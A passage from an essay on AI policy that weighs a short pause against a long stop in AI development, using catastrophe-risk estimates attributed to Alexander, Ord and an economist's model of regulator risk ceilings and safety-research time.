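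Whether a halt reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the danger comes from remaining at a stage of technology or from advancing to the next one. If a dangerous stage lasts 50 years and carries a 0.5% risk each year, the total risk is about 22%. Passing through it twice as fast cuts the total to about 12%, while halting partway lets the risk keep accumulating. But if the danger comes from the advances themselves, going faster does not reduce it, and a halt prevents it for as long as the halt lasts. Engineered germs are mostly a danger of the first kind, because people will have the means to make them every year from now on. Losing control of a new and more powerful AI is mostly a danger of the second kind. Someone who fears AI more than other dangers can therefore accept Aschenbrenner's argument for growth in general and still want to stop AI.

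In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a much shorter delay. A regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe from a leading company below a ceiling. It also promises that none of the company's new levels of ability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival does not take the lead. In Gan's main example, taken from the judgments of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, at full speed the company needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outdoes the best human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75%.

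Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. On the assumed figures, each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety, so all of them take about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If the research is half as productive, the regulator has to give up one of the promises.

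Gan finds that the company can do well by working only on safety at first and then following its original development plan. Computing power in the model quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can keep to the plan with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety work. On the assumed figures, the version with the smallest loss to customers begins with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years. Under a more cautious version, designed for less productive research, they lose 13%, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains at the lowest productivity for which it works.

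These results support a pause of about a year in which companies turn their computers over to safety research. They provide little support for a fifty-year stop, because the pause works by giving safety researchers far more computing power than they have now, and a long stop might give them less. An 8% chance of catastrophe is also far above what people accept from any other industry.

### Alexander's 20% against 50%

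Alexander puts the risk at about 20% with AI and above 50% without it. On those figures, the break-even formula clearly favours building AI now over never building it. If success with AI is as good as a muddled future, the break-even risk from AI is 50%, well above his 20%. Stopping for good would be better only if a muddled future were worth at least 1.6 times as much as success with AI.

His 50% is too high to use as *d*, since it includes recoverable declines. If 20 of the 50 points are deaths and the other 30 are declines that leave half the value of a muddled future, the threshold falls to 35%, which still favours going ahead. With Ord's 7%, the threshold would also be 7%, and stopping would be better if a muddled future were worth at least 86% as much as success with AI.

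But Alexander could also choose a short pause. A risk of 50% over a century is about 0.7% a year, so waiting two years adds a risk of roughly 1.4%. The wait still lowers the total risk if it brings the transition risk down from 20% to below 18.9%. That is a modest reduction to expect from two years of research, which explains how he can expect a grim future without AI and still favour short pauses.

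The first years of a pause would probably add less risk than this, because all the dangers he describes except an engineered pandemic build up slowly and are mostly a risk late in the century.

The result changes for a long stop. On his figures, fifty years without AI would carry a 29% chance of ruin if the risk were the same every year. That is more than the whole 20% he fears from AI, so the stop would be a mistake even if it made AI perfectly safe. If the transition risk fell by 5% a year, any wait of less than about 22 years would be better than launching at once. With a background risk of 7% a century, a fifty-year stop would carry less than a 4% chance of ruin and be close to the best choice.
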